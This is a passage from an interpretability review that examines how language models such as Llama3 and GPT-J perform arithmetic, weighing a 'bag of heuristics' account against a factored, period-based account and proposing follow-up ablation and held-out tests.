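In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) interpret arithmetic neurons differently. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, they sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types by when each neuron is active, such as when the first number is even or the result lies between 150 and 180. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and argue that Fourier features are only part of it.

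The ablations show that these neurons matter most on problems where their rules apply. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that matched that type's rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Removing neurons for several rules that matched the same problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't match it.

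The rules in these results may still be related. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with size, and a neuron for even numbers helps with the last digit. A network that had factored addition would contain both kinds. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B form groups by period, and the same groups are used for ordinary sums, weekdays, months and hours. This suggests more organization than a collection of separate rules, but the evidence comes from one layer of one model.

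For addition, the causal evidence favours a factored account of groups of neurons, and heuristics describe what individual neurons do. The filters in GPT-2-XL removed size and last digit selectively, which we would not expect if the model used a collection of unrelated rules. The case is weaker for other operations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it. In GPT-J, the helix also captured less of what the model used for multiplication and whole-number division than a general fit did.

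A more direct comparison would remove all the range neurons and, separately, all the residue neurons, and record the wrong answers in each case. The factored account predicts errors that are multiples of 10 in the first case and small errors in the second. To find the cause of ordinary mistakes, Nikankin and colleagues measured how strongly the matching neurons supported the right answer. Support was slightly weaker on problems the model got wrong, which either account could explain.

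### Steps that remain to be done

None of these studies removed each period group in turn from a large pretrained model and scored the answer's size and last digit separately. The closest experiment removed the two neurons with period 2. The table above gives predictions for the other period groups.

The error analysis is also incomplete. Researchers have counted how often wrong answers are off by a multiple of 10, but they have not predicted each wrong answer in advance, which Charton did for greatest common divisors. An investigator could read the model's size estimate and last digit from its activations, combine them by the nearest-number rule, and check whether the result matches the model's answer, especially when that answer is wrong.

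Held-out tests are harder to run on large language models because a model trained on huge amounts of text has probably seen most two-digit sums. Fine-tuning gives more control over which sums the model sees, but Zhou and colleagues held out random pairs, which leaves plenty of training examples for every pair of last digits. A stricter test would remove every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues describe the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a memorized table. A network with such a table should estimate the size of the missing sums correctly but get their last digits wrong, while a network that adds on circles might get both right. The test requires a pretrained model with little skill at addition, because otherwise the model could have learned the missing entry in pretraining.

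Success on two-digit sums doesn't imply success on longer numbers, so those need separate tests too. Most of these experiments used numbers that fit into a single token, so the model could use a good enough estimate instead of carrying. When a number spans several tokens, the model produces the answer one token at a time, and each token except the last can depend on a carry from the digits to its right. For 499,999 + 1, the first three digits of the answer are 500 instead of 499 only because of a carry that starts at the last digit. An estimate that is off by 1 could get those three digits wrong.
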